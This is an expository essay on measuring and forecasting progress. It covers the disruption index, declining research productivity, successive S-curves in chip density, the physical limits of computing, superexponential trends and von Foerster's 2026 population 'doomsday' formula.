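Even an accurate disruption index may not measure innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper with only three relevant later citations, two to the paper alone and one to both the paper and one of its references, scores 0.33. They also ranked countries by disruption, using data from a study that linked disruption to scientists' age. Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers counted as disruptive, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India came 26th and China 66th. The ten highest-scoring countries had an average of 2,608 authors, compared with 40,348 for the ten lowest-scoring. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect how scientists in small or poorly funded systems choose their references, perhaps citing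 local work instead of the international literature.

Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that found a decline in disruptiveness, and *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many of them. Many of these studies use the CD index or a variant, so they share its weaknesses and do not independently confirm the decline. Studies that do not use citations are more useful.

### The range of ideas

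Several researchers have measured ideas through the words that scientists use. In 2015 Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in article titles, using 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She compared samples with the same number of articles, so the count does not rise simply because scientists write more papers. She found that the range of topics grew in some periods and not in others, and that these periods did not necessarily coincide with growth in the number of papers. Articles by large teams also covered a narrower range than the same number by small teams. In a 2018 review in *Science*, Santo Fortunato and colleagues described the overall pattern as linear growth in the range of ideas alongside exponential growth in papers.

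A fixed number of titles can contain only so many different phrases, so this measure could not have grown exponentially for long, and its linear growth is less informative than it seems. It does show that the number of topics grew much less than tenfold while the number of papers grew tenfold.

The original study of disruptiveness also found that the variety of words in titles had declined, and that scientists were increasingly reusing word combinations from earlier titles. A study by Kedrick and others (2024), listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, followed the central concepts in 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016. The rate at which new concepts displaced old ones fell by about 16%, a modest decline and far smaller than the fall in the CD index.

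### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists approach the problem from the other end, by comparing a measured improvement with the effort that went into it. The best-known study is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. It starts from an identity that many theories of economic growth use:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the yearly percentage growth, for example in chip density or crop yields, divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once kept a technology improving by 5% a year and it now takes 10,000, research productivity has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired, rather than counting researchers directly.

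Moore's law is their clearest case, because the growth rate stayed at about 35% a year, compounded continuously, from 1971 to 2014. Over that time the semiconductor industry's research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

They then repeated the calculation elsewhere.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year |
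|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn yields (research on seeds) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |

Research productivity for corn fell by more than research effort rose, because yields were also growing more slowly in percentage terms. For drugs, it fell by less than effort rose, because the number of approvals nearly doubled.

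In medicine, Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved through lower death rates with the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, each trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006.

For the whole economy they used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists often treat its growth as a measure of new ideas. By the 2000s it was growing at a little over half its 1930s rate, although research effort was 23 times as large. At the average rate at which growth per unit of research effort has declined, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

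### Exponential growth that depends on growing effort

In some theories of growth, a fixed number of researchers can produce exponential progress forever, because each new idea makes the next one easier to find by just enough to keep the growth rate constant. In others, progress stays exponential only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Both kinds of theory predict the same straight line on a logarithmic chart, and they differ only in what happens when the number of researchers stops growing.

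Bloom and colleagues express the difference with one number. Let A be the level of technology, such as chip density, and S the research effort. Then

growth rate of A = a·S·A^(−β)

where a is a constant and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is zero, a constant S gives constant exponential growth. If β is positive, the same researchers produce a smaller percentage gain each year. With S constant, this is the general growth equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+k) with k equal to −β.

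β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate. For chips it is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of density makes the next percentage gain about 14% harder. For the whole economy it is about 3, so each doubling of productivity makes the next percentage gain roughly eight times as hard. Chips therefore have the mildest diminishing returns of the cases in the study. Their research productivity fell quickly because the industry advanced so fast, helped by rapidly growing research budgets.

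Suppose the industry had frozen its research effort in 2014. From the equation, the growth rate after t years would be

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. For chips, β·g₀ is 0.068, so the growth rate would halve after about 15 years, and density would then take four years to double instead of two. Over 30 years, density would rise about 300-fold, compared with 33,000-fold if the old trend had continued. For the whole economy, β·g₀ is 0.051, and growth would halve after about 20 years.

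Research budgets reveal that growth in chip density was becoming harder to sustain, which the density record up to 2014 does not. To keep up the same pace for the 43 years after 2014, the industry would need to increase its research effort another 18-fold.

Research effort can rise for a long time without population growth, as countries devote a larger share of their people and income to research and as new countries, most notably China in recent years, expand their research. AI systems that do research would be a new source of effort. But the share of people and income devoted to research cannot exceed 100%, and population grows slowly. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at the growth rate of S divided by β. If US research effort grew by only 0.5% a year, roughly as fast as the US population has recently grown, productivity growth from ideas would fall towards 0.16% a year, about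 a tenth of its average since the 1930s. This would be a milder version of Price's doomsday, with progress slowing but not stopping.

### Objections to the measurement

In a short comment, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. One could instead measure the absolute gain per researcher. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number of transistors that the industry added to a chip in a typical year. Research effort rose 18-fold, so by this measure research productivity rose about 165,000-fold.

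The choice of measure matters much less in the other cases. US corn yields have risen by about two bushels per acre a year since 1960, so the absolute gain has stayed the same while research on seeds rose 23-fold. Economy-wide total factor productivity more than tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, and its absolute gain per year nearly doubled, but research effort rose so much that the gain per researcher still fell more than tenfold. The percentage measure is also the right one for judging whether an exponential trend will continue.

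Some of the research effort may also have gone into improvements that the output measures leave out. After Dennard scaling ended, chip companies had to work on heat, parallel designs and new materials as well as on packing in more transistors, and customers benefited from that work too. Part of the 18-fold rise in effort therefore went into these other improvements, and research productivity probably fell by less than transistor counts imply. Similarly, seed companies have worked on resistance to weedkillers, which saves farmers labour even where it does not raise yields.

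As their numbers grow, researchers may duplicate more of each other's work. Two companies racing to solve the same problem may produce only one solution, so doubling the researchers may not double the ideas. Bloom and colleagues consider this possibility. If doubling the researchers multiplies effective effort by only 2^0.75, or about 1.7, the 18-fold increase in chip research shrinks to about ninefold, but research productivity still falls by about 5% a year. The difference between duplication and a shortage of easy ideas matters for forecasts, because only duplication would ease if companies cut their research.

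The figures for the whole economy are the weakest evidence. Total factor productivity is a residual, so it reflects recessions, bad management and errors in measuring capital as well as new ideas. Italy's was lower in the late 2010s than in 2000, although the country had not lost any technology. The measure also misses benefits that do not raise measured output, such as a free online encyclopedia. A slowdown in it could therefore have causes unrelated to research. The studies of chips, crops and drugs avoid this problem because they use physical quantities.

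Medical figures are hard to interpret because death rates also depend on smoking, diet and early diagnosis. A fall in smoking could save many lives in a year without any new clinical trial, while a trial may take a decade to change what doctors do.

Even if the measurements are right, they do not show that progress is about to end. *Draft for comment*, an essay posted to an online forum, argues that people outside academic economics have misread the paper and that ideas can get harder to find without progress stagnating. The dates support this. Research productivity was already falling in the mid-twentieth century, but rising research effort made up for it for decades, and the American economy was growing fast at the time. The fall therefore cannot by itself explain why growth slowed after the early 1970s.

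The choice of cases could also bias the result. Chips, corn and cancer drugs are old fields, and any field may get harder as it ages. If researchers move into younger fields where discoveries are easier, research as a whole could stay as productive as ever while every individual field declines. Bloom and colleagues tried to check this with data on publicly traded US companies, whose research moves from one product to another. They measured growth by sales, employment and market value, and found that research productivity fell by about 10% a year on average and declined in the great majority of companies. The result is noisy because sales and market value depend on much more than research. Companies that entered the market late or disappeared are also harder to follow, and they are the most likely to have worked on something new.

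## How successive S-curves can add up to an apparent exponential

Even if every research field gets harder as it ages, overall progress can be steady as long as researchers keep moving to younger fields. The same can happen within a single technology when each technique improves quickly, approaches its limit and gives way to another with a higher limit. *The real cost of sequencing* explains both Moore's law and the long rise in hard drive storage density as the sum of several S-curves.

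### How the curves combine

Suppose engineers introduce a new technique every ten years, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each technique follows a logistic curve that at first doubles every year. If we add the curves together, the total grows tenfold per decade, or doubles about every three years, because each curve is followed ten years later by one ten times as large. Growth speeds up and slows down within each decade, but the total stays within about 22% of a steady exponential. If we count only the best technique available at any time, the deviations are larger, at about 60% either way. Even those are hard to see on a logarithmic chart that covers a millionfold increase.

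A successor has to improve much faster than the overall trend because it starts far behind. At first, it adds almost nothing to the total. Suppose the current technique has a ceiling of 100 and the next one a ceiling of 1,000. When the current technique reaches its inflection point, the total is 62 with a successor and 61 without one. Five years later the totals are 139 and 108, and after ten years they are 621 and 111. A forecaster who looks only at the total cannot tell whether a successor exists until most of the current technique's growth is over.

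In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) calculates that the best time for a handover is when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90% complete. He chose the spacing that makes the growth rate rise and fall in a smooth wave, so the rule describes an ideal succession rather than a typical one.

The combined curve has no fixed slope. If replacements came every 15 years, the curve would still look exponential, but it would take 15 years to grow tenfold. A replacement can also steepen the trend, as electronics did for computing in the 1940s.

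### Chips, computers and customers

In computing, new S-curves have to take over from old ones in chips, in the rest of the computer and in the market. A faster chip is little use if the rest of the computer cannot supply it with data, and nobody will pay to develop the next chip unless enough customers buy the current one.

The best-known handover at the chip level came when Dennard scaling ended and manufacturers turned from making processors faster to using several cores in parallel. This solved the heat problem but limited how much faster the whole computer could get, because extra cores do not speed up work that must run in sequence. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, 100 cores make it only about 9 times faster.

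Programmers got around this limit by giving each core its own share of a larger body of data, instead of splitting a fixed job among more cores. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in the 1980s that if a tenth of the original work is sequential and does not grow with the data, 100 cores can do about 90 times as much work as one core in the same time. This approach suits web search and the training of AI models well, but it doesn't speed up a single sequential calculation. The succession of S-curves therefore kept one measure of computing on its old course while another, the speed of single tasks, fell behind.

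Supercomputers have sped up by more than rising transistor counts can explain. The fastest machine of 1965, the CDC 6600, performed about 3 million operations per second, and the fastest of 2015, Tianhe-2, about 34 quadrillion. That is roughly a ten-billionfold increase, or a doubling every 1.5 years. Doubling transistor counts every two years would account for a factor of about 30 million. The remaining factor of roughly 300 had to come from faster clocks, better designs and the use of many more chips in each machine.

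Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so chip sales must grow at a similar pace to pay for the factories. The number of people who use any one product follows an S-curve that levels off when everyone who wants the product has it. The industry has therefore needed a series of new markets, from mainframes to personal computers, phones and now AI.

### Waves in Intel's chip density

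Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for such waves in chips made by Intel and its predecessor, Fairchild. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the chip with the most transistors per square millimetre. This measure excludes the gains that come from making chips larger.

They first fitted two exponentials, with density doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards. Densities were above this fit in every year after 1999. A sum of two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, fitted better, and a sum of six fitted better still. In each of the six waves, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The waves lasted 7 to 11 years, averaging 9.

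| Wave | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of the rise | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Gain over previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 2 | 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19-fold |
| 3 | 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8-fold |
| 4 | 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11-fold |
| 5 | 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22-fold |
| 6 | 2008 | 9.5 | 8–10 million | 12- to 15-fold |

Burg and Ausubel link the first wave to flat transistors printed with light, the second to a new type of transistor, the third to gates made of silicon and the sixth to printing with deep ultraviolet light. These links are plausible but loose. For example, Burg and Ausubel link the fifth wave to Intel's 80486 processor, which is a product rather than an underlying technology and came out ten years before that wave's midpoint.

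Six waves need 18 adjustable parameters to describe at most 55 yearly values. To guard against overfitting, Burg and Ausubel used the corrected Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The two exponentials scored −26, two S-curves −40 and six S-curves −46. The improvement from exponentials to S-curves is large on this scale, and the improvement from two waves to six is much smaller, so the evidence for some unevenness is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of waves.

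The comparison also left out the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. In a random walk, a good year raises every later value, so the data stay above or below a fitted line for years at a time, the same pattern that counted against the exponentials. Burg and Ausubel also searched for waves by looking for steep rises followed by several flat years, which will occur in a random walk too.

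They then fitted one more S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves and projected that density would level off after one or two more waves, a step they call speculative. Density has since grown, and NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, ten to twelve times the ceiling of the sixth wave. The comparison is rough, because a manufacturer other than Intel made the H100 and graphics processors tend to be denser than Intel's chips. It also cannot settle the argument, because a seventh wave and steady doubling every 33 months would both bring a roughly tenfold gain in nine years.

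### Why the next ceiling is hard to see

Early data seldom reveal the ceiling of the current technique, which a forecaster would need to know to predict when a successor must arrive. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and someone measures it in years 0, 3, 6 and 9. The table compares the true values with three other curves, each with a different ceiling and with its growth rate and starting value adjusted to match the four measurements.

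| Year | True curve (ceiling 1,000) | Ceiling of 500 | Ceiling of 2,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 |
| 6 | 119 | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| 9 | 269 | 259 | 275 | 280 |
| 18 | 881 | 485 | 1,464 | 4,219 |

All three curves match the four measurements to within 8%. With errors of 10% in the data, nobody could choose between them, although their forecasts for year 18 differ by almost a factor of nine. A fifth measurement at the inflection point in year 12 would make the choice much easier, because the true value is then 500 and the curves predict 386, 582 and 692.

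A much larger set of trials led to the same conclusion. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence level as 95%. The rule requires data up to the halfway point, but a forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot tell whether the data have reached that point.

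Modis also warns that fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributed this to bad luck, since the error was within the expected range.

A long and accurate record makes it easier to tell a logistic curve from an exponential. *Distinguishing logistic curves*, a forum post, compares a logistic curve up to its inflection point with an exponential chosen to resemble it. On an ordinary chart, the two are never more than 2% of the ceiling apart. But at the far left, where the logistic curve has reached only 2% of its ceiling, the exponential is nearly 80% higher than the logistic curve. A logarithmic chart would show this gap clearly if the early measurements were accurate.

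Forecasts of how many people will adopt a technology have done better. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on past data for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and at only 5% of final adoption. But forecasters can often estimate the ceiling on adoption from separate data, such as the number of households, and they have no such figure for chip density. All 120 technologies had also completed their S-curves. For solar power, which has not, the 90% range for 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

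*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports that wind and solar power grow in pulses, and that simpler measures of their growth gave better hindcasts than fitted S-curves. Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law for anything that multiplies and competes for a limited niche. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) treats S-curves as empirical regularities with no causal force. For performance trends, Tankwa's view is safer, because a good fit to the first half of a curve cannot show that a niche exists or how big it is.

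### The argument that S-curves vanish in long records

Christopher Magee's group at MIT doubts that S-curves describe long-run performance at all. Singh and colleagues accept that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but argue that the shape does not persist. They reinterpret two classic examples. Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, found that components levelled off, but only within individual firms. Rebecca Henderson studied how chips are printed with light, where a supposed limit turned out to be temporary.

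The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Singh and colleagues track only the record performance in a whole field and exclude the histories of single products, companies and components. A series of records can never fall, and it does not show when the record passes from one company's technique to another's. Someone who believes in overlapping S-curves would also expect such a series to look exponential.

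But Magee's group also makes the stronger claim that performance improves exponentially for decades within a single field. They define a field by its function and the body of knowledge behind it, so a machine based on different science belongs to a different field. If they are right, the limits that matter must come from particular designs and materials rather than from the underlying science. Their evidence is measured performance in about 30 fields, but fields that stopped improving early are less likely to have long records, which would make exponential growth look more common than it is.

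Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts partly support both sides. Long records improved their forecasts about as much as expected if rates were constant, which fits the view of Magee's group. But unusually fast years tended to be followed by more fast years, as would happen during a wave.

### When no successor is ready

The random-walk and S-curve models give different forecasts after a slowdown. If progress is a random walk around a constant growth rate, a few flat years are due to chance, and the best forecast is that growth will resume at the old percentage rate from the current level. If progress is a chain of S-curves, the flat years may mean that a technique has reached its limits, and the forecast depends on whether anyone has a replacement.

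Computer memory gives an example of each outcome. Flash memory, which stores data in phones, reached a limit when its cells became too small to hold their charge reliably. In the 2010s manufacturers began stacking the cells in layers, and capacity kept growing. DRAM makers faced a similar problem, since each cell has to store enough charge for the chip to read. They have not yet brought stacked cells to market at scale, and the cost per byte has stopped falling. Airliners also stopped getting faster after jets replaced propellers.

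A forecaster can look for a successor by asking whether a better technique already works in a laboratory, how much higher its ceiling is and whether it improves faster than the old one. If no candidate is known, a long straight line on a chart is weak evidence that growth will continue. Growth could still continue, though, because companies may be developing a successor that outsiders don't know about.

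### Physical limits of computing

New technologies can keep succeeding old ones only until they reach physical limits, one of which is set by the size of atoms. Neighbouring silicon atoms are about 0.24 nanometres apart. Each transistor on the H100 takes up an area about 100 nanometres across, but its tightest parts are much smaller. Some insulating layers are only a few atoms thick, and electrons tunnel through a channel that is only a few nanometres long. One published calculation put the end of shrinking at around 2036, when devices would reach the Compton wavelength of the electron, a quantum length of 0.0024 nanometres. That is a hundredth of the distance between silicon atoms, so any device made of atoms must reach its limit much earlier.

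Stacking transistors in layers gets around the limit on area, but the heat from every layer must still leave through the same surface. Energy is therefore the more serious constraint. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. If one such operation erases about a thousand bits, which is a rough assumption, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. That leaves 18 doublings of efficiency.

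A working chip cannot get that close. Random thermal motion flips a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is now the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's minimum, the bit would flip constantly. To keep errors to one every few years on a chip that handles 10¹⁸ bits a second, E must be about 60 kT. This cuts the remaining efficiency gain to a factor of about 2,800, or 11 to 12 doublings. The efficiency of NVIDIA's best chips has doubled every 1.6 years, and at that pace they would reach the limit in about 18 years, around 2040. If the assumed thousand bits is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about five years.

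The limit applies to chips that erase bits and throw away the energy of each switch. In principle, a reversible computer could avoid most of this loss by never erasing its intermediate results and by recovering the energy, though it would have to run slowly. Reversible computing would then be the next S-curve, but nobody has built a competitive reversible computer.

Quantum mechanics sets a limit far beyond these that no design can avoid. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that speed, a computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees. If computers kept doubling in speed every 1.4 years, as NVIDIA's chips recently have in 16-bit arithmetic, they would reach even this limit in about 170 years.

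Burg and Ausubel note that such fundamental limits lie many orders of magnitude beyond current manufacturing, and that heat and cost may matter at least as much. If the price of a factory doubled every four years, one that costs $15–20 billion today would cost about $15–20 trillion in 40 years, so either the price or the number of new generations has to stop growing well before then.

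## Trends that ran faster than exponential

The longest records of information technology, which start in the nineteenth century, bend upward on a logarithmic chart, because doubling times were much shorter in 2000 than in 1900. Researchers disagree about whether this acceleration was smooth or came in a few jumps, as they do about the growth of the world's population and economy. Limits on heat, size and money should eventually bend every trend in computing downward.

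### Six series since the age of punch cards

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled in 2006. The series cover storage, bandwidth and the speed of computation, each measured both as plain performance and as performance per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century, when people stored data on punch cards and calculated on mechanical machines. The series include only devices that beat everything before them.

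Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. Nagy and colleagues used a curve that can bend either way:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(α+βt), a plain exponential. The formula solves the general growth equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+k) with k = −λ, so a negative λ means growth faster than exponential. The doubling time then shrinks by a fixed amount each year. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would fall by one year every 15 years, until it reached zero and performance became infinite.

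In all six series the estimated λ was negative and its 95% range excluded zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. Their model allowed errors to persist from one year to the next, which makes a long stretch above or below a straight line less surprising. But these errors still fade with time, unlike the shocks in a random walk, so the test may reject the exponential somewhat too readily.

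The estimated dates when performance would become infinite had margins of error too wide to be useful. Nagy and colleagues did not expect it to become infinite, and suggested that physical limits or the cost of chip factories might break the trends first.

They also doubted that the trends were hyperbolic. They tried a double exponential, and two plain exponentials joined at a break whose date they estimated from the data. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the joined exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best. All three curves fit the past closely, but their extrapolations differ enormously.

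An appendix gives a possible reason for the hyperbola. In its model, each record innovation needs many separate parts and arrives when the last one is ready, and its cost depends on how unlikely it was to arrive so early. The model produces a hyperbola only because it assumes a latest possible date for the last part, at which the cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite.

### The law of accelerating returns

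The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already proposed a cause for the acceleration, which he called the law of accelerating returns: better technology helps people build still better technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the equations for computing. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a given sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V:

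V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Combining them gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is plain exponential growth. To get faster growth, he adds the resources that people devote to computing, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and lets knowledge grow in proportion to both N and V:

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of knowledge (W) itself grows exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. Kurzweil also considered equations such as dW/dt = W², in which W reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejected them because finite matter and energy can hardly support infinite knowledge, and because he thought a double exponential matched the data.

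This result requires resources to grow exponentially forever, but spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy for long. It also requires each percentage gain in knowledge to be as easy as the last, and Bloom and colleagues found the opposite in every field they studied. If progress gets harder at the rate β they estimated, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·N·W^(1−β). In the long run, exponential growth in N then produces only exponential growth in W, at a rate of c₄/β, so even mild diminishing returns remove the double exponential.

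Kurzweil fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines, which can be written as

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The doubling time on this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.1 in 2005. From the curve he forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. One cent would buy as much around 2037, and $1,000 would match all human brains combined around 2049.

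### Three straight lines or one curve

In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), Jim Gray described the same history as three separate exponentials. He measured performance as operations per second times bits per operation, and divided it by the price of the system. This ratio doubled every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. The first curve covers machines before transistors, the second covers separate transistors, and the third covers chips with very many components. For large transaction-processing systems, Gray attributed the latest yearly doublings to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. Hardware improvements alone would have doubled the ratio about every 18 months.

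Several exponentials joined end to end can look very much like one accelerating curve. If Gray's three rates were exact and the switches came in 1960 and 1985, performance per dollar would have risen about 30-billion-fold between 1890 and 1999. A single double exponential can stay within a factor of about four of the joined exponentials over that whole period, a gap that is hard to see on a chart covering ten powers of ten. Extended to 2020, however, the double exponential is more than 1,000 times as high as the third exponential.

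The two readings differ over what drives the trend. If growth speeds up further growth, as Kurzweil argued, the rate should keep rising without any special event. If the rate rises only when a new technology takes over, it should stay the same until the next takeover, which may never come. The break Nordhaus found in the 1940s, when electronics replaced mechanical parts, supports the second reading. His data also support it because halving times lengthened between the 1950s and the early 1980s, whereas smooth acceleration would have shortened them.

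A researcher who is free to choose the breaks can fit joined exponentials to almost any history. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that choosing segments lets people tell whatever story they like. They also expected a two-piece fit to forecast poorly, because a trend that has broken once can break again.

### Computing since 2011

Growth in computing has since been slower than both readings predict. Gray's third line implies a doubling every year, and smooth acceleration implies that doublings should now take less than a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years, and that of ordinary processors has grown far more slowly.

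Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of nearly 200. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's curve reaches this level around 2016, about seven years too early. Counting less precise arithmetic would only partly close the gap.

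Progress in supercomputers and storage slowed too. The fastest supercomputer performed 34 quadrillion operations per second in 2013 and about 1.7 quintillion in late 2024, a doubling every two years, compared with every 1.5 years over the half-century to 2015. The storage company Backblaze paid about 11 cents per gigabyte for hard drives in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, so the price halved only every four to five years. These figures leave out bandwidth and do not exactly continue Koh and Magee's series, but they all show doubling times getting longer, whereas in the curves fitted in 2011 doubling times shrink or stay constant.

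### Eight centuries of small arms

The longest trend of this kind that anyone has reported concerns weapons. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from the longbows of about 1200 to the assault rifles of the 2000s. No single property improved steadily. The energy of the projectile, for example, rose and fell. They therefore combined four properties into one index:

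index ∝ V^2.0 · D^2.35 · M^0.61 · R^0.39

where V is the projectile's speed, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass and R the rate of fire. In the version they preferred, the logarithm of the index grows with the square of the time since 1200. The index therefore rose about 300,000-fold by 2015. Its doubling time fell from about 180 years in 1300 to 36 in 1700 and 23 in 2000. This growth is superexponential, but it stays finite at every date.

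The index is weak evidence that weapons improved this way, because Kott and colleagues chose the exponents to make the result follow a smooth curve. They fitted five curves and got a different index for each. The exponent for rate of fire was 0.02 when they assumed exponential growth and 0.92 when they assumed that the index's logarithm grew with the cube of time. They rejected the exponential partly because 0.02 is implausible for a property that armies worked so hard to improve. That is a reasonable judgement, but it means their choice of curve did not rest on the data alone.

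Two exponentials with a break in 1832 fitted best, both in closeness of fit and on the score that penalises extra parameters. The break falls in the decades that brought the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse gun, a breech-loading rifle. Kott and colleagues still preferred the smooth curve because it was simpler and had smaller average errors (11% against 15%) in three tests of forecasts for later years. Two of the tests used only data available in 1800, and the third used only data available in 1900.

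They also extended the curve to 2050, when the best weapon's index would be about six times today's. They then added up the gains that known research might bring, mainly from computerised aiming, heavier bullets and higher speeds, and got nearly the same figure. This check depends heavily on the assumption that better aiming will extend the effective range by 70%.

### The forecast of infinite population

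The most famous superexponential forecast was about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, but that humans can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates covering about two thousand years:

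N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was 7%. Population doubles whenever about half of the time remaining until 2026.87 has passed. That date has a margin of 5.5 years, and its decimal corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
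| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The 2026 figure is the United Nations estimate reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The US Census Bureau projected 8.2 billion for July 2026, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

The growth rate of world population began to fall long before the total fell behind the formula. Roodman dates the rate's peak to 1968, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), puts it in the early 1960s. In the mid-1970s the rate fell below what the formula requires, but the total had already run ahead of the formula, so it stayed ahead for almost two more decades. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science*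 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone who checked only the total would have seen no problem until the 1990s.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, explains why the population growth rate began to fall. Growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children died. Once few died, further declines in child deaths could add little to growth, and there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have. People also came to want smaller families. Ediev still thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive.

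In *Science* in 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall blamed the failure of von Foerster's 1960 population forecast on treating a passing demographic phase as a universal law. As a parody, he applied Japan's present rate of natural population decline to the whole planet and found that the last person would die on 5 May 3108. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some control to slow growth. The 1960 paper does call for a "peoplo-stat", a population thermostat, and recommends roughly halving the birth rate.

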